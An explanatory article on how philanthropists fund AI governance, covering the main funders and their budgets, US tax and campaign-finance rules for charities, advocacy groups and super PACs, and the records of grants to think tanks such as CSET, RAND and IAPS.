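# Philanthropic funding of think tanks and political campaigns for AI governance

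## The choice in front of a donor

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use advanced artificial intelligence. Examples include a law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and a company's policy on when to hold back a model. Donors who want better governance have two broad options. They can pay people to work out good policy and argue for it, or they can help elect legislators who already favour it.

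The main attraction for a donor is that a small private gift may influence a large public decision. Open Philanthropy's 2020 essay *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with an example from nuclear policy. In 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and other members wrote a report on what might happen to the arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter then stayed behind with the senators' staff to draft a bill. Congress put hundreds of millions of dollars into the resulting programme, which had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

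Donors should treat this story with some care. According to a footnote to the essay, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter walked in. The report's counterfactual impact, or the difference it made beyond what would have happened anyway, is therefore smaller than the warhead count suggests, though Nunn credited it with an "astounding effect". The case is also famous because it worked, and task forces whose reports no senator read rarely get essays written about them.

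Donors also come to the field because it is small. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate mitigation in 2023, about 20 times what they gave in 2024 to AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of these donors worry about catastrophe from very capable systems. Others, who also have a good deal of money, think heavy regulation is the greater danger, and they can fund think tanks and political campaigns too.

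### Where the money can go

Four kinds of recipient matter here, and American tax and election law treats them very differently.

- A think tank mainly does research. Its staff write reports, draft possible legislation and brief officials. Most are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code: gifts to them are tax-deductible, but they may lobby only within limits and may not campaign in elections at all. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, does this kind of work.
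- An advocacy group tries to get particular policies adopted, by lobbying legislators or by rallying the public. Many are 501(c)(4) non-profits, which may lobby without limit and do some election spending, and whose donors get no deduction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group in Washington, is one.
- A candidate's campaign takes contributions directly and spends them as the candidate chooses. This is "hard money", and the law caps how much each donor may give.
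- A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its advertising for or against a candidate counts as an "independent expenditure".

The boundary between the first two is blurry. Some 501(c)(3) charities do mostly advocacy, and plenty of think tanks have strong opinions. The term "policy organisation" covers both.

### Who gives, and how much

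The fullest public list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a non-profit that runs an open platform for grants. In the edition of 1 November 2026, one funder towers over the rest. Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, stands at $409 million for 2025 and an expected $1 billion for 2026. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The nine largest entries are these:

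| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | not given | $100M |
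| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

The entries and four smaller funders total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total. Both totals count some money twice because funders give through one another. Moskovitz funds three of the rows, since he backs Coefficient and also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons.

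The $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, $324.3 million from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. It leaves out grants that Coefficient has not published, and nobody outside the organisation knows their total. Several of the 2026 figures are even less certain. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that the organisation has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, as the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

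Sources differ on what the $1 billion covers. A recruiting post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gave about that figure for AI grants from Good Ventures alone, but a Coefficient Giving job notice described it as the total for AI and biosecurity together. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) is the clearest source. It lists $168 million committed in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026, with biosecurity counted separately, so by that account the $1 billion is for AI alone. However, those sums appear under the heading "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and it is unclear whether they include policy grants.

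### How much of it is for policy

The main problem with using these totals here is that they include technical research, such as experiments on AI models, methods for controlling them, and the computing power for that work. The "$1 billion" therefore greatly overstates the funding for better laws. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million approved in 2026, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend.

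Coefficient publishes no separate figure for policy, but subtracting its technical safety grants from its total gives a rough upper limit. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Taking that from $409 million leaves about $250 million, or about 60 per cent, for everything else. The limit is rough because the two totals may not cover the same grants. The true share for policy is probably much lower, because the remainder also includes training courses, career grants, computer security and some work on other catastrophes.

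Counting grants does not establish policy work's share of the funding either. The 2026 post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient's AI fund listed for 2025. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give where it does most good, and a reader there named five more grants of over $1 million each, including ones to the Center for a New American Security and to GovAI, a governance research centre. The poster had searched the list for the word "policy" and conceded that this was not a robust method. The safest conclusion is that policy work gets a minority of the grants. Its share of the dollars is unknown, but is probably also a minority and at most a modest majority.

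The sum is likely to grow. Governance grants have typically been fairly small. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), the organisation set up a separate team for US AI policy in July under Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient helped to fund early on. Each new grantmaker on the team should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*.

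Election money is separate, and much of it comes from people with a commercial stake in the outcome. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs on the 2026 midterms at $72.3 million, based on federal filings up to 6 November. Groups that want stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of it, and Leading the Future and its allies, who favour light regulation and a single national rulebook, spent the other $27.9 million. Leading the Future's main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with allied super PACs.

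The industry spends even more on lobbying. According to the forum post, eleven big technology companies spent over $105 million lobbying in Washington in 2025, though that total covers all the issues they lobbied on, not just AI. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm spent $310,000.

New AI fortunes may soon make all these sums look small. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects them to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That projection covers all causes combined and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

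### From think-tank grants to super PACs

Most of the well-documented cases are American because donors spend most of this money in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

- 2015–2020: Open Philanthropy makes its first grants with AI governance among their aims, beginning with the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Money for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, follows in 2017, for Georgetown's new centre in 2019, and for work at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2020.
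- 2022: This donor community backs a candidate for Congress for the first time. Carrick Flynn runs in a Democratic primary in Oregon and loses.
- 2024: Open Philanthropy gives $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a rare large grant to a 501(c)(4).
- 2025: Leading the Future forms to support candidates who want light regulation, and the Public First network forms to oppose it. In December President Trump signs an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
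- 2026: Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act, runs for Congress. In November the rival networks meet in a general election for the first time, in a year when Democrats gain more than 40 House seats.

For most of this period, donors who cared about AI policy gave to researchers almost by default, but since 2025 they have had to decide whether to do so.

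### Two questions

Much of the disagreement among donors is about which kind of giving changes policy more per dollar. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, has estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. This figure appears in a forum post whose author says they had not verified it. Such an estimate depends on how far donations shift a race, how much one legislator matters, and what a policy organisation would have done with the same money.

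The other question is whether electoral giving reduces support the cause needs. Think tanks can work with both parties at once, but candidates who lose an election may resent the donors who paid for advertisements against them. If one party comes to see AI safeguards as the other side's project, its politicians and voters may turn against them, an outcome known as partisan entanglement. This would undermine coalitions that Coefficient, the field's largest funder, is funding, since Watney's new team there lists "durable cross-partisan coalitions" among its goals.

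This second question also affects the arithmetic of the first. In its 2020 essay, Open Philanthropy calculated how the risk of harm changes a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose that a third of the cases in which nothing happened do harm instead, which creates a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 units. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

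## Which kinds of giving the law allows

In American law, the bigger the tax break on a gift, the less politics the gift can pay for. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), a guide by Congress's tax staff to the rules for non-profits, describes this pattern. The two extremes are private foundations, which can spend nothing on election campaigns but whose donors get a deduction, and super PACs, which can spend all their money on campaigns but whose donors get no deduction.

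### Private foundations

A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that gets its money from one or a few sources, usually a person, a family or a company. Donors can deduct their contributions, though under less generous rules than for other charities, and the foundation's public tax return lists their names.

A foundation can pay for research and policy analysis. If it pays for lobbying, it owes a tax of 20 per cent of the amount, and a manager who knowingly approved the payment can owe 5 per cent, up to $10,000. If the foundation then doesn't recover as much of the money as it can, it owes a further 100 per cent. Campaign spending carries the same taxes and also puts the foundation's charitable status at risk.

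"Lobbying" here means asking legislators to support or oppose legislation, or urging the public to ask them. It generally excludes non-partisan analysis of a bill if the analysis doesn't advocate action, and it excludes attempts to persuade a government agency about a regulation. So a foundation can pay for a study of how an AI liability bill would work, or for experts who press an agency to tighten export controls on chips.

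Foundations can also support charities that lobby, as long as the grants are not earmarked for lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it does a little lobbying on state mental health law. The foundation makes a grant for the charity's general work and owes no tax when the charity later spends the money on lobbying.

When a grant has no earmark, the charity decides how much to lobby, and its own legal limit applies to that choice. If the grant were earmarked for lobbying, the foundation would be paying for the lobbying and the charity would be acting as its agent. The Treasury regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), exempts a general grant "to the extent" that it is not earmarked, so a partial earmark exposes only that part to tax.

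A similar rule covers grants for a particular project. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may give up to the amount the charity has budgeted for the project's non-lobbying work that year. If $150,000 of a $1 million project budget is for lobbying, the foundation can safely give up to $850,000. The Alliance for Justice's *How can foundations support policy change* points out that the foundation does not need to forbid the charity to lobby with the grant.

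Foundations can even fund a 501(c)(4), but only for charitable work such as research, and they must track how the recipient spends the money.

### Public charities

A 501(c)(3) organization is either a private foundation or a public charity, and most think tanks are public charities. Public charities typically draw on a wider range of donors than foundations do, though some, such as universities, qualify because of the type of institution they are. A charity generally reports to the IRS the names of donors who give $5,000 or more, but the public does not see those names.

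The ban on campaigning covers more than endorsements. A charity breaks it by rating candidates, even on neutral criteria such as professional competence. During a campaign, sending voters a list of legislators' votes on a narrow range of issues can also break it. An AI safety charity that mailed voters a scorecard of AI votes in October would be taking a serious risk. It could probably publish the same votes in its ordinary newsletter if the newsletter went to its usual readers, was not timed to an election and contained no comment on anyone's fitness for office.

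Lobbying is legal for these charities as long as it is not a "substantial part" of what they do. The default test has no fixed number. One court found lobbying substantial at roughly 16 to 20 per cent of a group's spending, and another found that less than 5 per cent of a group's activities was not. Charities that want more certainty can choose a formula under section 501(h) of the tax code, which limits lobbying by the dollar. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists the bands. For a charity that spends $5 million a year, they work out like this:

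| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| **Total: $5 million** | **8% overall** | **$400,000** |

At most a quarter of the $400,000 limit, or $100,000, can go to "grass roots" lobbying, meaning urging the public to contact legislators. If the charity spent $500,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the extra $100,000, or $25,000. It would lose its tax exemption only if its spending over four years exceeded the limit for that period by more than 50 per cent.

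The formula is much tighter for large organisations. No charity that uses it may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying, and the cap applies once a charity's total annual spending reaches $17 million. A think tank with a budget of $50 million can therefore spend only 2 per cent of it on lobbying. Congress set the formula's dollar amounts in 1976 without indexing them for inflation.

An individual donor can normally deduct a gift to a charity that does some lawful lobbying, but not if the donor earmarks the gift for lobbying.

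### Advocacy non-profits

A 501(c)(4) may do nothing but lobby, so long as the lobbying serves its purpose. Campaigning must not be its "primary" activity, but federal tax law does not say how to measure that. The usual reading is that campaigning must stay below half of the organisation's spending, according to *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, a report by the AI policy news site Transformer. The IRS proposed a clearer rule in 2013, received more than 150,000 comments and dropped the proposal the next year.

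The line between campaigning and discussing an issue is also unclear. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) that favours stronger AI safeguards, ran advertisements with the message that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call and urge him to stand firm on AI. Transformer notes that this is not necessarily campaigning under IRS rules, because the advertisements did not tell anyone how to vote. The IRS considers all the circumstances, including whether a message names a candidate, expresses approval of the candidate's positions or runs close to an election.

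Donors to a 501(c)(4) owe no gift tax on their donations, and the public does not learn who they are. Since 2020 the organisation has not had to report their names to the IRS either, although it must keep them in its own records.

Some groups run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side, as the Center for AI Safety does. The law treats the two as independent if they are separately incorporated, keep separate books and pay each other a fair price for shared staff and offices. Donors can then deduct a gift to the charity for research and make a second, non-deductible gift to the 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit.

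### Candidates and parties

Hard money is the most tightly capped kind of giving. The Federal Election Commission's chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists an individual limit of $3,500 per candidate per election. A primary and a general election count separately, so one person could give $7,000 to a candidate who ran in both. According to Stoetzer's *Contribution limits for 2025-2026* (2025), the limit covered elections up to 3 November 2026. The commission adjusts it for inflation in odd-numbered years, so a new figure is due in 2027. A donor may support any number of candidates. These gifts are not deductible, and campaigns must disclose their donors. Campaigns still prize them because a dollar the candidate controls goes further than one an outside group spends.

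Companies cannot give to federal candidates, but they can set up a political action committee, or PAC, that collects money from their employees. Anthropic's PAC, called AnthroPAC, takes money from staff and none from the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. An individual can give such a committee up to $5,000 a year.

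Individuals can give considerably more to a political party, up to $44,300 a year to each national committee plus up to $132,900 for each of certain special accounts, such as the one for legal costs. Party money became more useful to candidates on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court, in *NRSC v. FEC*, struck down the federal limits on how much a party could spend in coordination with its own nominee. The limit had been $65,300 for most House races.

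The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) summarises the Court's reasoning that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption, or the appearance of it, meaning money exchanged for official acts. Opponents of unlimited coordination feared that donors would use parties to get around the $3,500 cap. The Court answered that existing rules guard against this, because a gift to a party that the donor directs to a particular candidate counts as a gift to that candidate.

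That last point means the ruling does little for donors whose only concern is AI. They can give a party more than they can give a candidate, but they cannot tell it to spend the money on the legislators who wrote the best AI bill. The ruling also did not change the rules for outside groups, so super PACs and 501(c)(4)s still cannot coordinate their spending with candidates (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026, *NRSC v. FEC*). Hong and colleagues, who are lawyers at Skadden, expect both to remain popular because they can accept gifts of any size.

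### Super PACs and dark money

Super PACs can take money from companies and unions as well as individuals, and they must disclose their donors' names.

That disclosure has a large gap, because a super PAC's donor can be a 501(c)(4). The public record then shows the non-profit's name but not its funders. This is a common form of what campaigners call "dark money", which the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) defines as election spending by groups that do not disclose where the money came from. For example, Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that at least $26 million reached a cluster of Democratic super PACs at the end of the midterms through a non-profit that was only weeks old. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about it.

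Donors who want to stay anonymous in this way must also give up some control over how their money is spent. If they give $200 or more to a 501(c)(4) specifically for advertisements that back or oppose a candidate, the organisation has to name them when it reports the spending to the FEC.

Federal law bars companies with federal contracts from contributing to federal candidates, parties and political committees, including super PACs, but their employees may still give. Several AI companies sell to the government. Anthropic, for example, won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. A contractor would also break the law by giving money to a 501(c)(4) and earmarking it for a super PAC.

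The ban is weak in practice. The same article reports that the FEC fined one contractor $56,000 for giving $300,000 to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that the search company Perplexity, another contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI.

### Following $1 million

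Suppose a wealthy American has $1 million to give and saves 35 cents in federal income tax on each dollar deducted, about the most the 2026 rules allow. The sums below leave out state taxes and the rules that tie deductions to a donor's income.

| Route | Amount that arrives | Cost to the donor after tax | What it can pay for | Does the public see the donor's name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | $1 million | $650,000 | Research, and grants to charities with no earmark for lobbying | Yes |
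| Public charity | $1 million | $650,000 | Research and limited lobbying | No |
| 501(c)(4) | $1 million | $1 million | Unlimited lobbying and some campaigning | Usually not |
| One candidate | $7,000 | $7,000 | The candidate's campaign | Yes |
| Super PAC | $1 million | $1 million | Election spending independent of candidates | Yes |

For the same personal cost of $1 million, the donor could give a charity about $1.54 million. A dollar to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC therefore has to do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar to a charity to be an equally good use of the donor's money. This tax difference matters when comparing political gifts with gifts to a think tank, but it does not affect Stein-Perlman's fivefold estimate, which compares two kinds of non-deductible gift. Money already inside a private foundation can never go to a campaign, so the comparison does not apply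 to it.

The $1 million given to the charity also adds little to what it may spend on lobbying. If the gift raises the charity's yearly spending from $4 million to $5 million, its lobbying limit under section 501(h) rises by only $50,000, from $350,000 to $400,000. The charity can still spend the whole gift on research. If it already spends more than $17 million a year, the gift adds nothing to the limit.

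Hard money has the opposite problem, as the donor would run out of good candidates long before running out of money. A donor giving each candidate the full $7,000 would need 142 candidates to use up almost all of the $1 million, and probably could not find that many with strong views on AI.

At a 501(c)(4), the limit on campaigning applies to the organisation's total spending, not to each gift, so all of this donor's $1 million could go to elections if the organisation spent enough of its other donors' money on something else.

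### Anthropic's restricted gifts

The recipient of a restricted gift agrees to spend it only on a stated purpose. Such promises are harder to interpret when an organisation has several donors, because a dollar given for one purpose can free up another dollar for a different purpose. Anthropic's donations to Public First Action are the best example in this field.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) described both gifts as "exclusively" for public education and policy work, and wrote that neither could go towards influencing "the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level. Anthropic did not disclose the restriction on the first gift until April, after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by contractors. Until then, many news outlets, including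 Transformer, had assumed that the money would pay for election advertising.

Public First Action does fund elections. Between April and June it sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, an allied super PAC that backs Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The transfer is not evidence that Public First Action broke its agreement, because other donors had given more than enough to cover it. When Axios published *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Anthropic had given only $20 million. The other $60 million or so came from other donors, though their share was somewhat smaller if the total includes money that the allied super PACs raised directly.

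Even so, Anthropic's gift may have made more election spending possible. Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $60 million in unrestricted donations and spends all of it. If campaigning must stay below half of its spending, it can spend just under $30 million on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, its total spending rises to $80 million, and it can spend just under $40 million on elections. All of that can come from the other donors, so the gift raises the legal limit on campaign spending by $10 million without the organisation breaking the company's restriction.

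Anthropic's gift to Public First Action freed other money for elections if the organisation had already planned a large education campaign. If it would otherwise have spent very little on education, the gift mostly paid for extra education. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the organisation does not publish its donors or its plans.

If Public First Action honours the restriction, no Anthropic money pays for campaigning, which helps the company comply with the contractor ban. The restriction would have far more force if Anthropic were the only donor, because the organisation would then have nothing to spend on elections. However, "education" could still cover advertisements like the one praising Gottheimer, depending on how strictly the two sides read their agreement. The restriction also does not bind the people who work at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1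 million of his own money to Public First's bipartisan super PAC, and the gift is on the public record.

### Donors outside the United States

Federal law, at 52 U.S.C. § 30121, bars foreign nationals from giving or spending money in federal, state or local elections in the United States. The ban covers foreign companies and non-profits as well as individuals, and it applies to money sent through someone else. Foreign citizens with permanent residence in the United States are exempt. A Swiss non-profit such as Macroscopic can therefore fund a think tank in Washington, but not a super PAC. It can also fund a 501(c)(4)'s policy work if the recipient keeps that money out of elections. Such a gift raises the same question of whether it frees other money for campaigning.

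A charity in England and Wales may campaign for a change in the law if the change would further its charitable purpose, and no formula like section 501(h) limits its spending on this. Campaigning must not become the charity's only purpose, and the charity may never support a party or candidate. British election law has traditionally relied on limiting what parties, candidates and outside campaigners spend, whereas American law limits what donors give to candidates. A donor in London can therefore fund a think tank on much the same terms as a donor in New York, but has much less scope to pay for a large independent advertising campaign at a general election.

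## Funding think tanks and other policy organisations

A grant to a think tank pays for staff time. Whether a law changes depends on how the staff use that time and on officials the donor doesn't control.

Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million in funding in 2025, according to the organisation's job notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. That is well below the rough ceiling of $250 million, and about a third of the organisation's AI total if the two figures count the same grants. The $140 million overstates spending on American policy, because the team also funds international work, training and technical projects such as methods for testing models.

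### From a grant to a law

Building a think tank starts with hiring. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), a major reason for the grant was the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. His team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology and a former Pentagon cyber official. Officials tend to take advice from people they have worked with, so a donor who funds such a team is partly paying for trust its members built over decades. But other employers want these people too. Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, and he moved to the White House in March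 2021.

CSET planned to track technology abroad and write reports and briefings with practical options for policymakers. A report can come too early to be useful, and Open Philanthropy thought this might happen at CSET because the risks of advanced AI were still speculative. A report can also be sound and well timed but answer a question that no official is asking. To screen for this, Coefficient Giving looks for research aimed at a specific audience and checks whether any of the likely answers would matter for policy. Citation counts do little to show whether research is useful to officials, since most citations come from other researchers.

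Some organisations place people inside government, where they can comment on drafts that are still circulating. Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Critics say such staff loans give donors a way to influence government. Buchanan replied that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

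A placement is wasted if the host office loses its role, which can happen quickly. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a 2026 guide from Horizon, which places experts in government, reports that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy until that year, when a presidential order gave it a leading role in AI security. The same order gave only a consulting role to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, an obvious place for a technical fellow.

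Someone also has to draft the bill or order, which must define the companies it covers, name an agency to enforce it and set a penalty. A poor definition can make a good idea fail, and opponents may get the most important clauses removed in negotiations. Donors easily overlook this work because it produces nothing to publish.

Think tanks use briefings and testimony to present their written work to policymakers. In the Nunn–Lugar case, according to Open Philanthropy, Nunn recalled that he and Lugar brought in colleagues after Carter's presentation and built a consensus within three to four weeks. Few briefings have this much effect, and some change little because the officials who requested them already agreed.

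Finally, a bill needs a coalition large enough to pass it. Coefficient Giving's job advert *PO/SPO, Strategic Communications*, which closed to applicants in January 2026, lists polling, coalition building, training for spokespeople and advertising campaigns among the things the new hire might fund. Coalitions fail when their members want different bills or the other side has more votes.

If a proposal must pass all six steps after the hiring (analysis, placement, drafting, briefing, testimony and coalition) and has a 70 per cent chance at each, its overall chance is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. That figure is not a literal estimate, because real proposals can skip steps and a good team improves the odds at all of them. The calculation is more useful for deciding where to spend. Raising the weakest step from 30 to 60 per cent doubles the overall chance, while raising a strong one from 90 to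 95 per cent improves it by only about a twentieth.

### What the main grants paid for

These are the best-documented grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and its partner foundation Good Ventures:

| Recipient | Years | Total of the listed grants | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019–2021 | $101.9M | Starting and running a research centre |
| RAND | 2023–2025 | $27.0M | Policy training, research and a technology policy centre |
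| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2024–2025 | $15.2M | Running a small specialist think tank |
| Technology Policy Fellowship | 2022 | $2.9M | Placing 15 people in government and policy organisations |

The CSET total includes renewals of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. According to CSET's website, the second renewal was $42 million and would fund the centre through 2025. It came five months after Matheny left, so the funder evidently decided that CSET could continue without him.

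Open Philanthropy continued to fund Matheny's work after he became head of RAND, a large research institute that works mainly for the US government. He could spend the grants there at his discretion. He used the first, $5.5 million in April 2023, to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). The next, $10.5 million that October, had further uses that included a centre for China studies and support for RAND's graduate school, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024) and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) each list another $2.5 million. A further $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security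 Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy. The total is higher than these figures show, because the funder also mentions a July 2024 grant without giving its size.

A gift that one person can spend at their discretion avoids months of negotiation over budgets. However, the donor's due diligence then consists almost entirely of judging that person.

The fellowship is much cheaper. Open Philanthropy (2022) spent $2,869,940 on the year's 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including grants to some of the host organisations. Five fellows went to the federal government, including one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to the Pentagon's policy office. The other ten went to think tanks and other non-profits such as Brookings and Carnegie. The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI, so only part of the money was spent on AI policy.

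The Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs the best-known programme of this kind. It received $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that draws on tax filings. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports in its recommendation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows and that all who had finished were still working in policy or public service.

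That is a good retention rate, but people who apply for a policy fellowship presumably already want a policy career. A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Founders Pledge interviewed fellows, who said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, but it cautions that it is too early to judge the effect on their careers. It is even harder to tell whether the fellows have changed any policy.

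The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a specialist think tank that studies AI standards, international agreements and the governance of computing power. An early grant of $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy paid for salaries and other running costs, and Open Philanthropy (2024) added $828,049 in April of that year. In 2025, IAPS received $11.5 million over two years, or $5.75 million a year, which is well above Coefficient's usual starting range of $200,000 to $2 million a year. A small organisation can therefore grow fairly large in a couple of years if its main funder likes its work.

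### How the largest funder's strategy has changed

In 2020 Open Philanthropy was wary of backing particular laws. It cared mainly about "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it could not tell which laws would make the transition to it safer. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. The essay uses the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether success would be good or bad.

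Open Philanthropy mostly funded activities that looked useful under many possible policies, such as research into which goals were worth pursuing, scholarships, career advice, and centres such as CSET that could advise governments. It funded advocacy only for the few aims it had come to trust, such as better ways of gaining confidence that an advanced system will behave as intended. It feared that CSET might attract regulators too soon, and supported the centre partly because its leaders shared that fear.

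Waiting for certainty was a reasonable policy for funders while few legislators were thinking about AI. Its drawbacks grew once legislators started writing bills, because a funder that waits leaves the drafting to others.

The current strategy is more openly political, though still not tied to any one bill. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2020 essay, has handed responsibility for American policy to Caleb Watney and renamed the old team "AI Governance & International Policy", according to Coefficient Giving. Watney describes the job as having "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". Coefficient Giving wants Watney's grantmakers to identify where new organisations are needed, recruit people to start them, and build coalitions that can survive a change of government. In an earlier hiring round, it sought a political strategist with experience of running or funding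 issue campaigns.

Coefficient Giving also makes grant decisions faster than it used to. It says that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and that many grants are far larger than before. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress that policymakers use, received $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four years.

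Coefficient is short of staff rather than money, which matters for other donors. In January 2026 it closed its open call for governance proposals so that its staff could look for gaps themselves. Applicants they don't think to approach may now struggle to be considered. In the call, Coefficient also suggested that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally find other funders. A donor with $100,000 and good contacts in Washington may therefore achieve more by making a small, early grant than by adding to a large one that Coefficient would have funded anyway.

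### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, the most ambitious American AI policy up to that time. It required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies also had to share their safety test results and describe how they protected the model from theft.

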